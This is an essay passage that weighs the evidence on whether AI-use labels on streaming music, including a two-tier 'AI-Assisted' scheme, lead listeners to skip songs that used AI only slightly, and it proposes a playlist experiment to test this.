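Some people worry that any AI label will stigmatise musicians who used AI only a little. In TechRadar's *Apple Music is flagging AI slop before Spotify has even started*, Rowan Davies predicted that most listeners who saw Apple's tag on a song with a tiny AI portion would assume the whole song was AI-generated and skip it. Davies, a self-described passionate music fan, would also skip a tagged song.

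Apple's tag has only one level. Supporters of the July system can reply that its AI-Assisted label is meant to prevent this confusion. Youbeat argued that a single label would distort both categories. Glazier told the Wall Street Journal that artists should be free to use AI in their creative process and that transparency was "the best way to have it both ways".

This reply works only if listeners notice the difference between the labels and judge music labelled "AI-Assisted" less harshly. The little evidence available suggests that they don't. The readers of AI-labelled headlines tended to assume full automation, and the participants in Ujčič's experiment responded to the AI-assisted song much as they did to the fully AI-generated one.

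AI labels did little harm in the listening experiments, but those results may understate the problem for artists, because most participants had to hear the music before they judged it. According to University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. After up to a minute of listening, people rated the same AI-generated song just as highly with an AI label as with a human one, yet they remained 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music. Streaming listeners see an icon before pressing play, when the dislike of AI seems to be strongest, so an artist could lose people who would have enjoyed the song.

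More explanation might help but could also backfire. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a news study in which detailed disclosures about AI use and human oversight lowered trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detail.

The evidence supports the worry slightly more than the reply, but it is too thin to settle it. It doesn't support replacing the two labels with one, which would leave listeners no way to recognise minor AI use. The sponsors could learn much more from a fairly cheap experiment. They could put the same song in a playlist with a black tile, a white tile or no tile, count how many people skip it, and then ask them what they think the tile meant.
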